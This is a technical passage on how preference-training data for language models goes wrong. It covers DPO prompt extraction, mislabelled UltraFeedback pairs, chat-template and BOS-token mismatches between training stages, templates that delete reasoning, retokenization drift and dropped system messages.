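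Extracting the prompt from messages can also go wrong if the two copies of the prompt differ. Suppose someone strips a trailing space from the user's question in the chosen column but not in the rejected one. The two messages no longer match, so the code treats the question as part of each response, leaving the prompt empty or with only a system message if the row has one. Because the two questions differ slightly, their tokens' contributions to the loss may not cancel, even under plain DPO.

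### When the prompt has the wrong name

The code extracts a prompt from any row that has "chosen" and "rejected" columns but no "prompt" column. It cannot detect whether the prompt is inside those columns or in a separate column under another name.

Hugging Face's DPO page shows how to convert Code-Preference-Pairs, a dataset of programming answers, by renaming "input" (the task) to "prompt" and "accepted" (the better answer) to "chosen". If a user renames only "accepted", the row looks like one with an implicit prompt, where the prompt is the opening text that both answers share. In the row that Hugging Face prints, both answers begin "Here is an example of a nested loop in Python", so the extraction function would take at least those words as the prompt. The model would be trained without the task, and the function would raise no error.

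If the two answers differ from the first character, the extracted prompt is normally empty. EasyDeL's copy has one exception. Before splitting, the code checks whether the character before the first difference is a space. When the difference is at position zero, the code checks position −1, which in Python means the last character of the text. If the chosen answer ends in a space, the code splits there, so almost the entire chosen answer becomes the prompt and each response is a single character.

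These faults are worse than a split inside a word because they remove the question from the whole row. The loss can still fall, because even without the question the model can learn that chosen answers are longer, more polite or better formatted. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the prompts reached the model.

### A prompt that appears twice

The opposite fault occurs when a row has a "prompt" column and also repeats the prompt inside "chosen" and "rejected". UltraFeedback Binarized, the preference dataset used to train Zephyr-7B-beta, has this layout. Its "prompt" column contains the question as text, while "chosen" and "rejected" contain the whole conversation as messages. In *ORPO/DPO dataset clarification*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, qxakshat posted a row with a text prompt column and asked how to prepare such data for DPO.

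If a trainer simply joins the columns, the question appears twice in the training sequence. In the sky example, the sequence would begin with "What color is the sky?" as bare text, followed by a user header, the same question again, an assistant header and the answer. The mask would treat everything after the first copy as the response, including the second copy of the question.

Under plain DPO, the repeated question's terms cancel in the loss, but the model still learns the preference in a context that users will never create. Under SimPO, or with an added SFT term, the model also trains on the user's question, as it would with a faulty mask.

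Long prompts can also leave little or no room for the answers. Under TRL's default limit of 1,024 tokens, a 500-token question that appears twice leaves fewer than 24 tokens for the answer once the role markers are included. If the question has 512 tokens or more, both answers are cut off entirely. The two sequences are then identical, so the pair has a loss of 0.693 and no gradient for the whole run.

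The 2024 code that EasyDeL copied guards against this fault. If a row has a "prompt" column, the code checks whether the prompt and the chosen response have the same format. In UltraFeedback Binarized they don't, because the prompt is text and the chosen response is a list of messages. The code therefore ignores the "prompt" column and correctly extracts the prompt from the two conversations.

The guard leaves a row unchanged if its columns have matching formats. If the prompt is a list of messages and the other two columns are whole conversations in the same format, the prompt therefore appears twice. The same happens if the prompt and both conversations are text, which a user can cause by applying the chat template too early. The forum post *What is the correct way to parse data for DPO?* points out that an official TRL example converted the chosen and rejected conversations to text without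 separating out the prompt. If the row also has a text prompt, the guard does not remove the duplicate.

Mixed rows can also make it unpredictable whether the trainer applies a chat template. In EasyDeL's file, the function that decides this picks one of the recognised columns from an unordered set and checks only the first message in it. If "prompt" is text and "chosen" is a list, the result depends on which column the function picks, and that can change between runs because Python may order the set differently. The guard prevents this for preference pairs if it runs first, because it gives all three columns the same format.

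Recent versions of TRL may handle such a row differently from the older code. The Hugging Face documentation from 2025 lists the guard as "maybe_extract_prompt", but the page for version 1.12.0 lists only the extraction function that the guard called.

A reply to qxakshat describes a simpler method for datasets with only chosen and rejected columns, in which the first message becomes the prompt and the rest become the response. This works for a single question and answer. But if the conversation starts with a system message, that message alone becomes the prompt and the user's question becomes part of the response. In longer conversations, every later user message also becomes part of the response. Using the longest common prefix of the chosen and rejected conversations as the prompt handles both cases correctly, as long as the conversations differ only in the final answer.

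### How a column's name changes the text

The column name, "prompt" or "messages", sets the data type, so the same message can produce different text depending on which column it is in. In the earlier Phi-3 example, the data type determined whether the question was followed by the start of an assistant turn or by an end-of-text marker.

EasyDeL's copy of the template function adds a generation prompt when it formats "prompt", but not when it formats "messages", which it treats as a complete conversation. For a preference pair, the function formats the prompt alone, then formats the prompt and chosen response together, and removes the first string from the front of the second, leaving the response. With Phi-3, the response starts directly with "It is blue." and ends with an end-of-turn marker and an end-of-text marker.

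DPO itself is fairly well protected from a mix-up between "prompt" and "messages", because the function rejects a row that combines "messages" with "chosen" and "rejected". The risk is higher when developers generate new responses to build pairs. If they keep their questions under "messages" and format them with this function, the model has to continue from an end-of-text marker instead of an assistant header. That alone could make the responses poor, and they would then go into the dataset as examples of what the model normally writes.

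For models that use tools, Hugging Face asks for an additional "tools" column that describes each available function, such as one that switches on the living room lights. The chat template usually puts these descriptions into the system prompt. EasyDeL's copy of the code makes the tools argument optional, so it still runs when no tools are passed. The model would then learn to prefer one tool call over another without having seen what either tool does.

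Plain text has a smaller version of the problem, because the space between the prompt and the response has to go in one column or the other. Hugging Face's examples put it in the response, with "The sky is" as the prompt and " blue." as the response. In *Extra space at start of completion*, mnoukhov reported that a dataset following this rule ended up with two spaces, because TRL's default template for simple fine-tuning already added one.

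An extra space in both responses does little harm under plain DPO, since the space usually cancels and only the context changes slightly. A space in only one response can do more harm. In *Data Utilities*, the sample row for converting pairs to unpaired data has the prompt "The sun is", the chosen response "in the sky." and the rejected response " in the sea." Only the rejected response starts with a space, so the chosen text reads "The sun isin the sky." This is just a slip in a documentation example, but if every row of a real dataset had it, DPO would train the model to leave out the space, because that would reliably separate chosen responses from rejected ones.

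### When a bad answer is in the chosen column

A row can have the right column names and format and a clean split, and still label the worse answer as the better one. This happened in UltraFeedback, one of the most widely used preference datasets.

The original UltraFeedback dataset contains prompts, responses from several models and scores on several aspects of quality, but no "chosen" or "rejected" column. A script has to turn the scores into labels, and different scripts produce different labels. One of Hugging Face's example scripts converts UltraFeedback into unpaired data, and its sample command names the output after the helpfulness of GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses.

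The dataset used to train Zephyr-7B-beta relied on an overall score that accompanied a written critique of each response. In late 2023, Argilla, which makes data-labelling software, loaded the dataset into its own tool and sorted it by the highest-rated chosen responses. Some of the top responses were clearly poor. The team then displayed the critiques next to the scores and found very negative critiques with an overall score of 10, the maximum.

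The team soon found hundreds of similar cases, reported the bug and told the Hugging Face group behind Zephyr. It later narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. An automated check would probably have missed them, because 10 is a valid score and the responses were ordinary text. People could spot the error only by reading the responses and critiques together.

Argilla built new pairs without waiting for a corrected score, using the average of four other ratings, for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. This changed the chosen response in about half of the cases. On 1 December 2023, Argilla released Notus 7B v1, trained on the new pairs. It started from the same SFT model as Zephyr and used the same recipe, so the preference data was the only difference.

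| Test | Zephyr-7B-beta | Notus 7B v1 |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 12.74 | 15.16 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.07 | 63.03 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.45 | 54.37 |
| Average of seven academic tests | 52.15 | 52.89 |

The gains are small. On AlpacaEval, the gap between the two models is less than the sampling error, which is about one percentage point for a win rate near 91% on 805 prompts. The TruthfulQA result is unreliable for both models because UltraFeedback contains prompts from that test, as Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* acknowledges.

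The comparison also can't show how much harm the scoring error did. UltraFeedback has tens of thousands of prompts, so 2,000 bad examples can't explain a change in half of the chosen responses. Most of the changes must come from replacing one scoring rule with another. Argilla left open whether the critique scores or the averaged ratings would work better once the bug was fixed. A fair test would correct only the faulty scores and retrain Zephyr with everything else unchanged.

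Even so, changing so many labels had surprisingly little effect on the results. Perhaps either response was a reasonable choice in many of the changed pairs. The benchmarks may also be too coarse to detect the difference. The published scores are consistent with both explanations.

Even when the average score is computed correctly, which response ranks higher can depend on how the criteria are weighted. If one response scores 5 for helpfulness, 5 for instruction-following, 3 for honesty and 4 for truthfulness, and another scores 3, 4, 5 and 4, the first wins by 4.25 to 4.00. If honesty counts double, the second wins by 4.2 to 4.0. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) raises this issue for UltraFeedback's binarised labels, and points out that when helpfulness conflicts with safety, a single label has to favour one of them. The trainer receives only the two columns, so it treats a narrow win that depends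 on the weighting the same as a clear one.

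## What goes wrong when the chat template differs between stages?

Different programs usually apply the chat template at different stages of a model's training and use. Each program loads its own copy of the template or has its own formatting code, so the format can change from one stage to the next.

| Stage | What can differ | What the model may then receive |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | The user may choose a format that is new to the base model | Unfamiliar markers, which this stage can teach |
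| Sampling of responses | The server may have a newer tokenizer or its own template | A prompt with an extra token or a different header |
| Scoring by a reward model | The reward model usually has another template | Foreign markers, or an answer without its reasoning |
| Preference training | The trainer renders the stored messages again | A different response from the one that earned the score |
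| Evaluation | The benchmark program may apply no template | A bare question without role markers |
| Deployment | The server may fall back on a general format | Markers from another model family |

### The format that supervised fine-tuning sets

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model a format that every later stage should match. The choice of format itself seems to make only a small difference. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.0 with five templates on an early version of the data for *Tülu 3*, an open recipe for training chat models, and averaged the results over their benchmarks.

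| Template | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tülu, with EOS in place of the newline after each assistant message | 53.0 |
| Zephyr | 52.9 |
| Tülu 3, without the newline | 52.8 |
| Tülu 2 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3 | 51.6 |

The top four are within 0.4 points of each other. When Lambert and colleagues later trained their final 8-billion-parameter SFT model with five random seeds, the average ranged from 59.8 to 60.1, so much of that gap could be chance. The Llama 3 template scored one point below the next one, which is harder to attribute to the seed. These scores compare SFT models trained with different formats, before any preference training. They don't measure what happens when a model learns one format and is then given another.

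Lambert and colleagues removed the newline from their chat template to avoid inconsistent generation in later steps of their pipeline, even though the resulting template scored 0.2 points below the best one.

### Markers from another model family

In Qwen2.5's vocabulary, the marker that opens a turn is a single token, number 151644. Llama 3's vocabulary has no such token, so a Llama model trained on text with Qwen's markers receives each marker as several smaller tokens.

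| | How the sky question reaches a Llama model |
|---|---|
| Llama's own format | User header, question, end-of-turn token |
| Qwen's format | Several text fragments, "user", question, several text fragments |

The end of the answer causes a bigger problem than the fragments before it, which are only context. Neither the chosen nor the rejected response contains Llama's real end-of-turn token, so training never directly adjusts the probability of that token. If the recipe includes an SFT term, the model also learns to output Qwen's end marker as visible text.

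A user who deliberately gives a model another family's chat format needs to do more than copy the template. The function in Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* copies the template, adds the missing tokens to the vocabulary, sets the same EOS token in the tokenizer and the model, and enlarges the model's table of token embeddings. The added tokens are untrained, so supervised fine-tuning has to come before DPO.

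The same fault can appear after training. *`tool-call`: allow `--chat-template chatml` w/ `--jinja`* (ochafik, 2025) made llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, fall back on ChatML when it can't parse a model's own template. ChatML is the general format that Qwen's markers come from. The fallback keeps the server running, but a model trained on Llama headers would then receive markers it wasn't trained on.

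Two programs can also implement the same chat format differently. *Tokenization Gotchas* compares the same Llama 2 conversation in Hugging Face's template and in Axolotl, a fine-tuning program, and finds one extra space after the BOS marker in Axolotl's version. Such a difference is easy to miss, but it can change the first tokens of every example.

The template may be missing altogether during evaluation. In lm-evaluation-harness, a program that runs benchmarks, users have to turn the template on with a flag, according to its chat-template guide. Without the flag, a chat model receives a plain line beginning "Question: What color is the sky?" with no user or assistant header. The flag also removes the space that the program otherwise puts before the answer. A word with a leading space is often a different token from the same word without one, so the flag can change both the context and the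 token whose probability the benchmark measures.

### A wrong or missing end marker

In the forum post *Why does tokenizer.apply_chat_template() add multiple eos tokens?*, a user prints Llama 3.1's template and asks why an end marker follows every message instead of only the last one. The template is correct because Llama uses an end-of-turn token to close each message and a separate end-of-text token to close a whole document.

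If a server stops generation only at the end-of-text token, generation continues after the model has finished its answer and output the end-of-turn token.

| | Output for the sky question |
|---|---|
| Server stops at end-of-turn | "It is blue.", end-of-turn |
| Server waits for end-of-text | "It is blue.", end-of-turn, user header, an invented question, and so on |

If this happens while developers are sampling responses for preference pairs, many answers in the dataset will continue into invented conversations. A judge may reject some of them for that reason alone, and DPO would then train on an error caused by the server's settings.

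A template can also leave the marker out, so that the trained response is only "It is blue." If both responses in every pair lack the marker, the model's ability to stop has to come from supervised fine-tuning. If only one response in a pair lacks it, the effect on the loss is lopsided, as explained earlier.

### Two BOS tokens, and tokenizers that change after release

Llama 3's template begins with a BOS marker, and its current tokenizer adds another to any string it encodes. A program that renders the conversation as text and then tokenizes it therefore gets two BOS tokens. hpsun reported this for Llama 3.1 in *two BOS token id is right?*. Another user couldn't reproduce it because their code rendered and tokenized the messages in a single call, which adds only one.

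In *begin_of_text is added twice by the preprocessor*, a user printed the token numbers from a Llama model's preprocessor.

| | First tokens of the sequence |
|---|---|
| Correct | 128000, 128006, 882, 128007, 271 |
| With the fault | 128000, 128000, 128006, 882, 128007, 271 |

The four tokens after BOS (128000) make up the user header and its two newlines.

When Meta released Llama 3, its tokenizer did not add a BOS token by itself. pcuenq's *Update post-processor to add bos* later changed that. As a result, the same code that rendered the chat template before tokenizing got one BOS token with the old version and two with the new one.

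Meng and colleagues ran into the same problem with SimPO. They trained their released Llama 3 models with the original tokenizer, and their code notes warn that the updated one occasionally produces two BOS tokens when used with the inference engine vLLM, which can affect evaluation results. They ask users to check that every evaluation prompt has exactly one BOS token, and they recommend the older tokenizer to anyone who trains a Llama 3 model and tests it with their templates on AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard. They do not report how large the effect is.

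The closest available figure is for the opposite fault, a missing BOS token. In *Missing BOS token in tokenized text*, a developer at RLHFlow, which publishes reward models, explains that Llama 3's tokenizer changed twice after the project had finished its work. RLHFlow trained its reward model without BOS, so it also deletes the token when running the model. The developer puts the effect at less than 1% of the reward model's accuracy.

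That figure is informal, reported without a test set or sample size. It also concerns a single score for a finished conversation, whereas a benchmark such as AlpacaEval depends on long generated answers, in which one changed word affects everything after it. Even when the server always picks the most probable token, a second BOS can produce a completely different text, though not necessarily a worse one. A reply in the preprocessor thread suggests that the duplicate has little effect on quality, but gives no measurement.

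If the effect on a benchmark is also below one point, it would not overturn the main SimPO result. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meng and colleagues report length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 of 44.7% for SimPO and 40.3% for DPO. The effect could still reorder methods with closer scores, such as DPO and R-DPO, a variant that scored 41.1%. Ruling that out would require a direct test that changes only the number of BOS tokens.

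In DPO training, a duplicate BOS token changes only the context. Either the policy and the reference model both read two BOS tokens during training and the policy reads one at inference, or both read one during training and the policy reads two at inference.

The duplicate has also been hard to remove permanently. ochafik changed llama.cpp to drop BOS and EOS from the template's output to prevent it. llama.cpp's *common : fix double bos, use common_chat_templates for add_bos and add_eos* later fixed another cause: the program's input settings could disagree with the template, which stopped the program from removing the second token.

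### A response rendered without its prompt

Llama 3.1's template puts a BOS marker in front of the first message in the list, which is correct when the list is a whole conversation. If a trainer renders the prompt and the response separately and then joins them, the response is the first message in its own list, so the template gives it a BOS marker and a new assistant header.

| | After the user's question |
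|---|---|
| Rendered together | End-of-turn, assistant header, "It is blue.", end-of-turn |
| Rendered separately | End-of-turn, assistant header, BOS, assistant header, "It is blue.", end-of-turn |

Under plain DPO the extra tokens cancel, but the model learns its preference after a doubled header that will never occur in use. With an SFT term, it also learns to begin its replies with BOS and another header. If a template inserts a default system message, the separately rendered response may get one too.

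EasyDeL avoids this by rendering the prompt and response together, but this works only if the full text begins with exactly the same characters as the prompt. Models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1 break this condition. In *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models*, lewtun shows that their template ends a generation prompt with an opening think tag, which marks the start of the model's reasoning. The template leaves that tag out when it renders a finished answer.

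The tag and the newline after it are eight characters long. A trainer that removed the prompt by length alone would cut eight characters too many, turning "It is blue." into "ue." A trainer that first compared the two texts would detect the mismatch.

### Templates that delete reasoning

Reasoning models write their working between think tags before they answer. This takes up a lot of space in a long conversation, so some templates remove the working from earlier turns. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* presents this pruning as a useful feature of Qwen3. It suits a chat server, which only renders completed turns, but a trainer uses the same template to render the answer it is about to train on.

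Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* has an example in which the user wants to know 2 × 3 and the assistant calls a multiplication tool.

| Messages in the conversation | How Qwen3's template renders the assistant's message |
|---|---|
| Question, tool call | Assistant header, empty pair of think tags, tool call |
| Question, tool call, tool's result | Assistant header, tool call |

The empty think tags in a message disappear once another message follows it. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) traces this to one condition in the template, which adds empty tags to a message without reasoning text only if that message is the last one. The template is therefore not prefix-preserving, because adding a message can change how earlier ones are rendered.

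The tags in this example are empty, so no reasoning is lost. But the same tool call would now have different formatting in two preference pairs from the same conversation. In a pair about the tool call, both responses begin with the empty tags, but the tags are missing when that call appears in the prompt of a pair about the final answer.

Hugging Face tested 19 model families, and only Qwen3 failed. The test only adds a tool result after a tool call, so a template can pass it and still delete reasoning elsewhere. DeepSeek-R1 is among the families that passed.

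In *Tokenizer config's chat_template removes everything*, jamesbraza quotes the line responsible in the distilled R1 models' template. If an assistant message contains a closing think tag, this line splits the message at the tag and keeps only the last part. DeepSeek added the line in a later commit, so two people who downloaded the same model at different times could get different training text from one dataset. Such changes are hard to review. For example, *Deepseek-R1*, a proposed edit to the official R1 template, replaces one line of a configuration file, but that line contains the entire template.

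The quoted rule applies to every assistant message, not just those from past turns. This makes no difference on a chat server, because the current answer doesn't exist yet when the template runs. In training, the current answer is already in the list of messages, so it loses its reasoning too. In lewtun's example, the model answers "What is 1+1?" with a few sentences of working and then a solution, but only the solution is left after rendering.

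### What remains of a preference pair about reasoning

Suppose a dataset is meant to teach better reasoning. In one pair, both responses work out 17 × 6, and an annotator prefers the one with the sounder working. The table shows what the DeepSeek rule does to three versions of this pair.

| Original pair | Chosen text after rendering | Rejected text after rendering | What DPO trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
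| Sound and faulty working, same final answer | "102" | "102" | Nothing |
| Sound and faulty working, answers worded differently | "The answer is 102." | "102" | The wording |
| Sound working, and working cut off at the length limit | "102" | The whole unfinished working | Answering without working |

In the first version the two sequences are identical, so the model learns nothing from the pair. If 40% of the pairs in a dataset were like this, the average loss could never fall below 0.4 × 0.693, or about 0.28. A developer who saw the loss level off might blame the learning rate or the quality of the labels.

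The second version does train the model, but on a feature the annotator may not have cared about. For example, if the chosen answers tend to be full sentences, DPO trains the model to write full sentences.

The third version is the most harmful. The template deletes reasoning only if it finds a closing tag, and a rejected response that was cut off at the length limit has none. The rejected response therefore keeps all of its working, while the chosen response loses its working. DPO then lowers the probability of writing out the working and raises the probability of answering immediately, which is nearly the opposite of what a dataset meant to improve reasoning should teach. The practical damage depends on how much the effect carries over to deployment, where the generation prompt includes the opening think tag that these training examples lack.

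When a conversation has several user turns, prompts can also differ in how much old reasoning they contain. Fireworks AI, which trains and serves open models, documents two main modes. One removes reasoning from before the latest user message, and the other keeps it all. The default can change between versions of a model. GLM 5.1 and 5.2 remove old reasoning by default, while GLM 5.3 keeps it. DeepSeek V4 keeps reasoning across user turns when the dataset row declares any tools and removes it otherwise. Adding a tool description that neither response uses can therefore change the prompt.

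When a mode removes old reasoning, Fireworks AI splits an SFT conversation into several examples, one for each user turn, so that the model can train on every answer with its reasoning intact. For DPO, it renders each side of a pair only once, without splitting it. This matters little if the two responses differ only in the final turn, since the earlier turns are only context. If the responses span several user turns, the comparison leaves out all the reasoning before the last user message. Fireworks AI advises users to pick the mode they will use when serving the model.

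### When the judge and the policy use different formats

Developers usually train a reward model with its own chat template, which may come from a different model family than the policy's. The safe approach is to give the reward model the messages and format them with its own template. If it receives the policy's already formatted string instead, that string contains another template's markers, as in the earlier Qwen and Llama example.

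This fault is harder to find than one in the DPO trainer, because it isn't visible in the final dataset. The stored messages are clean, and the only error is in which response is labelled chosen and which rejected. However, the labels depend on the difference between two scores, so the ranking doesn't change if the foreign markers lower both by about the same amount. RLHFlow's figure of less than 1% suggests that a reward model can tolerate one missing token, but it doesn't show how well a reward model handles a whole foreign format.

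Templates can also differ in whether they keep the model's reasoning. Suppose the reward model's template removes the working and the DPO trainer's template keeps it. The reward model then scores only the final answers, but DPO raises the probability of the preferred response's whole text, including working that the reward model was never given. If the settings were reversed, the reward model would score the working as well, but DPO would train only on the answers.

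lewtun came across a related fault while using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. One of the rewards was for putting the reasoning between think tags. Qwen and Llama models learned to earn it almost immediately, but the distilled DeepSeek models did not. lewtun's explanation was that the template had removed the tags before the check. A reply in the thread points to another cause. The opening tag is part of the generation prompt, so the model's own text never contains it, and the check required both tags. Either way, every response would get zero for format. GRPO learns from differences between responses, so a reward that is always zero teaches it nothing.

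### When sampled text turns into different tokens

Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed dataset, while online methods, including reinforcement learning and online DPO, train on responses the model has just written. The model produces these responses as tokens, but many programs store them as text and tokenize them again for training, which may produce different tokens.

vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, written with a Microsoft Research team in October 2025, gives the example of the word "HAVING". A model may write it as "H" and "AVING", while the tokenizer later splits the same word into "HAV" and "ING". The text looks identical, but the trainer now updates tokens that the model didn't choose.

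Suppose the model gave "H" a probability of 0.6 and "HAV" a probability of 0.01. As shown earlier, the push on a token's own score is proportional to $1-p$, which is 0.4 for "H" and 0.99 for "HAV". The update is therefore about two and a half times as strong, and it acts on the wrong token.

The DPO loss is still valid in this case, because the policy and the reference model both score the new tokens. Reinforcement learning methods often compare a token's probability when the model wrote it with its probability during training. If the tokens have changed, the two probabilities no longer refer to the same sequence. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a system for training large models, warns that this corrupts the gradient without any error message. NVIDIA lists changed tokens as one of three causes of mismatched probabilities between generation and training.

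Until recently these warnings came without measurements. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often the fault occurs. They sampled responses from four models on addition and school maths, converted them to text and tokenized them again. The tokens changed in 5.2% of responses in the worst case, which was Qwen2.5-0.5B on school maths with a chat template. Excluding that model's results on school maths, the figure was at most 0.39%. Affected responses differed in only 2.6 tokens on average, so no setting had more than 0.08% of all its tokens change.

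They also measured how sensitive training is to such changes by deliberately splitting tokens, far more often than the fault does, and comparing the resulting update with the normal one. They compared the size of this change with the difference between updates on two separate batches of data. Splitting about one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as switching to another batch. Splitting an early token moved it 1.65 times as far as splitting a late one. The changes pointed partly in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might add up over a training run instead of cancelling out.

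The effect on the finished model is less clear. Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on the same responses, but split a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. Their planned analysis excluded two pairs and gave a clearer lead of 2.9 points, but they note that the exclusion rule favours that result. Changing only the order of the training data produced differences with a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Since real pipelines alter at most 0.08% of tokens, against 10% in this test, harmless-looking changes in tokenization are probably a minor problem for most short, single-turn tasks.

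Dong and Qin use a very small model to prove that giving the affected tokens a different weight can't correct the fault in general. Take the four strings aa, ab, ba and bb, and train on ab. If each string is one token, all four share one set of probabilities. Raising ab lowers the other three by different amounts, so the ratio of ba to bb changes unless they were equally likely. If each letter is its own token, the model has a separate set of probabilities for what follows b. Training on ab doesn't change that set, so the ratio of ba to bb stays the same whatever the weight. The two updates can agree only if both are zero. The proof doesn't extend to real language models, whose shared parameters link these probabilities.

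Programs can avoid the problem by storing the original token IDs. vLLM can return these IDs with each response. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a training system that keeps them from turn to turn and tokenizes only the new messages.

Conversations with tools are at greater risk because the round trip can change the text as well as the tokens. A server reads the model's tool call into a data structure and later writes it out again, and the spacing may differ. Some servers also repair broken calls, according to vLLM. The trainer then receives a correct call where the model made a mistake, so training can't correct the mistake. Dong and Qin wrote nine test cases of this kind, and the text changed in all nine. When they applied a chat template again to six conversations, the text stayed the same in only two. They chose these cases themselves, so the results don't show how often this happens in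 practice, and their training measurements don't cover changes to the text.

Storing token IDs doesn't help if a program deliberately rewrites the conversation, for example by deleting old reasoning or replacing a long history with a summary. The later turns then follow a prompt that the model never produced. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last edit as the prompt and training only on what follows. For a long task with regular summaries, that may leave a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

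## What does a model learn when system messages are dropped, inserted or always the same?

A system message can change which of two answers an annotator prefers. The same annotator may choose the shorter answer when the message is "Answer in one short sentence." and the longer one when it is "Explain everything in detail." The preference label therefore makes sense only together with its message. But templates and data-preparation scripts handle system messages differently, so training may use the same label with a different message or none.

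### How one message can reach the model

The table shows what comes before the answer in the sky example, leaving out the role markers.

| Handling | Text before the answer |
|---|---|
| Kept as its own turn | System: "Answer in one short sentence." User: "What color is the sky?" |
| Dropped | User: "What color is the sky?" |
| Replaced by a default (Qwen2.5) | System: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." User: "What color is the sky?" |
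| Folded into the user's turn (Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2) | User: "Answer in one short sentence.", a newline, "What color is the sky?" |
| Split across roles (GPT-OSS) | System: reasoning effort and knowledge cutoff. Developer: "Answer in one short sentence." User: "What color is the sky?" |

System messages are often lost before the template runs. For example, a script that builds the "prompt" column from the user's question alone leaves the system message out. Qwen2.5's template then adds its identity line, as it does to any conversation that doesn't start with a system message. A user can prevent this by supplying an empty system message, but the template still writes the system header and end marker, so the input contains an empty system turn rather than no system turn.

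Defaults also change within a model family. According to Qwen's documentation, models from Qwen3 onwards have no default system message. If a dataset has no system messages, Qwen2.5's chat template adds an identity line to every example, while Qwen3's adds nothing.

SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, has a longer default system message. In the examples in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), it lists a knowledge cutoff date, today's date and the reasoning mode, followed by any custom instructions. If a developer renders a whole dataset in one day, every example has the same date, while the finished model receives a new date each day. That difference alone probably matters little. The template can also alter a message that it keeps. It treats "/think" and "/no_think" as switches for the reasoning mode and deletes them from the text, so a folder name such as "/thinking" becomes "ing".

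Folding the system message into the user turn keeps its words but removes the boundary between the developer and the user. If a user types "Answer in one short sentence." on the line above the question, the model receives exactly the same string as it would if the developer had put that instruction in the system message. The preference label still makes sense, because the instruction is in the prompt. But the model can't learn from such data to give a developer's instruction priority over a user's.

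OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models have separate system and developer roles. According to XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, the system role holds the reasoning effort, built-in tools and details such as the knowledge cutoff. What other formats call the system prompt goes in the developer role, along with any function tools. Software that copies the role "system" unchanged from an older dataset would put the line about short sentences in a turn that GPT-OSS uses for other information.

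### What is left of the preference without the message

Suppose a dataset contains a brief answer A and a thorough answer B. A is the preferred answer under the system message "be brief", and B is preferred under "be thorough". With the messages in place, the two comparisons have separate contexts, so the policy can favour A in one and B in the other, and the loss can approach zero.

If a script drops the messages, both kinds of pair have the same prompt, so the policy has only one margin $m$ for A over B. Let $p$ be the share of pairs in which A is the chosen answer. The average DPO loss is then

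$$\mathcal{L}(m) = -p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(m) - p$, so the loss is lowest at

$$m^* = \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The values in the next table are calculated from these formulas, not measured. The last column shows the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A rather than B when $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Pairs in which A wins | Best margin | Lowest loss | Change in the odds of A over B |
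|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 | None |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.673 | 58 times |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.500 | About 1 million times |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.199 | About 6 trillion times |

With an even mix, the model learns no preference between A and B, because half the pairs train it towards A and half towards B. The average loss can't fall below its starting value of 0.693.

An 80/20 mix does more harm, because the model learns the majority's preference unconditionally. The margin includes the factor $\beta = 0.1$, so to reach a margin of 1.39 the two log-ratios have to differ by 13.9 nats, which multiplies the odds by $4^{10}$. If both answers were equally likely under the reference model, the trained model would almost never write B, although B won in a fifth of the pairs. Real runs normally stop well short of this optimum, but they move towards it. Meanwhile the loss falls from 0.69 towards 0.50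 and the model ranks 80% of the pairs correctly, so the run looks like an ordinary one with somewhat noisy labels.

The calculation assumes that the same two answers appear with both labels. In many datasets each pair appears only once, so a large model could memorise the labels and reduce the loss below these values. On new questions it would still have to rely on the general pattern, such as that shorter answers usually win.

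Replacing every system message with one default gives the same result, because all the pairs again share one prompt. The model then learns the majority's preference in the context of the default message.

### Preference data that needs its system messages

Some developers deliberately collect pairs in which the system message determines the winner. Meta's Llama 3 team did this to make its models easier to steer. Annotators wrote system prompts covering length, format, tone, persona and similar traits, then talked to the models and judged how consistently each one followed the prompt over the whole conversation. The team used these preferences for reward modelling, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO. The Llama 3 paper doesn't report a separate score for this data, so its contribution to the finished models is unknown.

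In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) took about 66,000 instructions from existing preference datasets and had GPT-4 Turbo write three system messages for each. Every message combines preferences about style, the reader's background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. For a Python question, one message describes a mentor who shows people with basic programming knowledge several ways to solve a problem. GPT-4 Turbo then answered each instruction once under each of its three messages, which gave 197,000 responses.

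To build a preference pair, Lee and colleagues kept one of the three system messages and used the answer GPT-4 Turbo had written under it as the chosen answer. The rejected answer was written under one of the other two messages. It may be an excellent answer to a different request, and only the system message explains why it was rejected. If a script dropped the messages and the selection among the three was random, any answer would be as likely to be chosen as rejected, which is the even mix in the table above.

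The system message that Lee and colleagues kept also has to come before both answers. If an implicit-prompt dataset stores each answer with a different system message, the trainer can't extract a shared prompt.

Lee and colleagues trained versions of Mistral 7B v0.2, which they called Janus. They tested the models on 921 combinations of an instruction and a new system message, and GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers from 1 to 5. They compared four versions of the SFT data to find out which part mattered.

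| System messages in training | Responses in training | New system messages (out of 5) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| Default | Generally helpful | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| None | Tailored to varied messages | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Varied | Tailored to varied messages | 4.17 | 7.74 |

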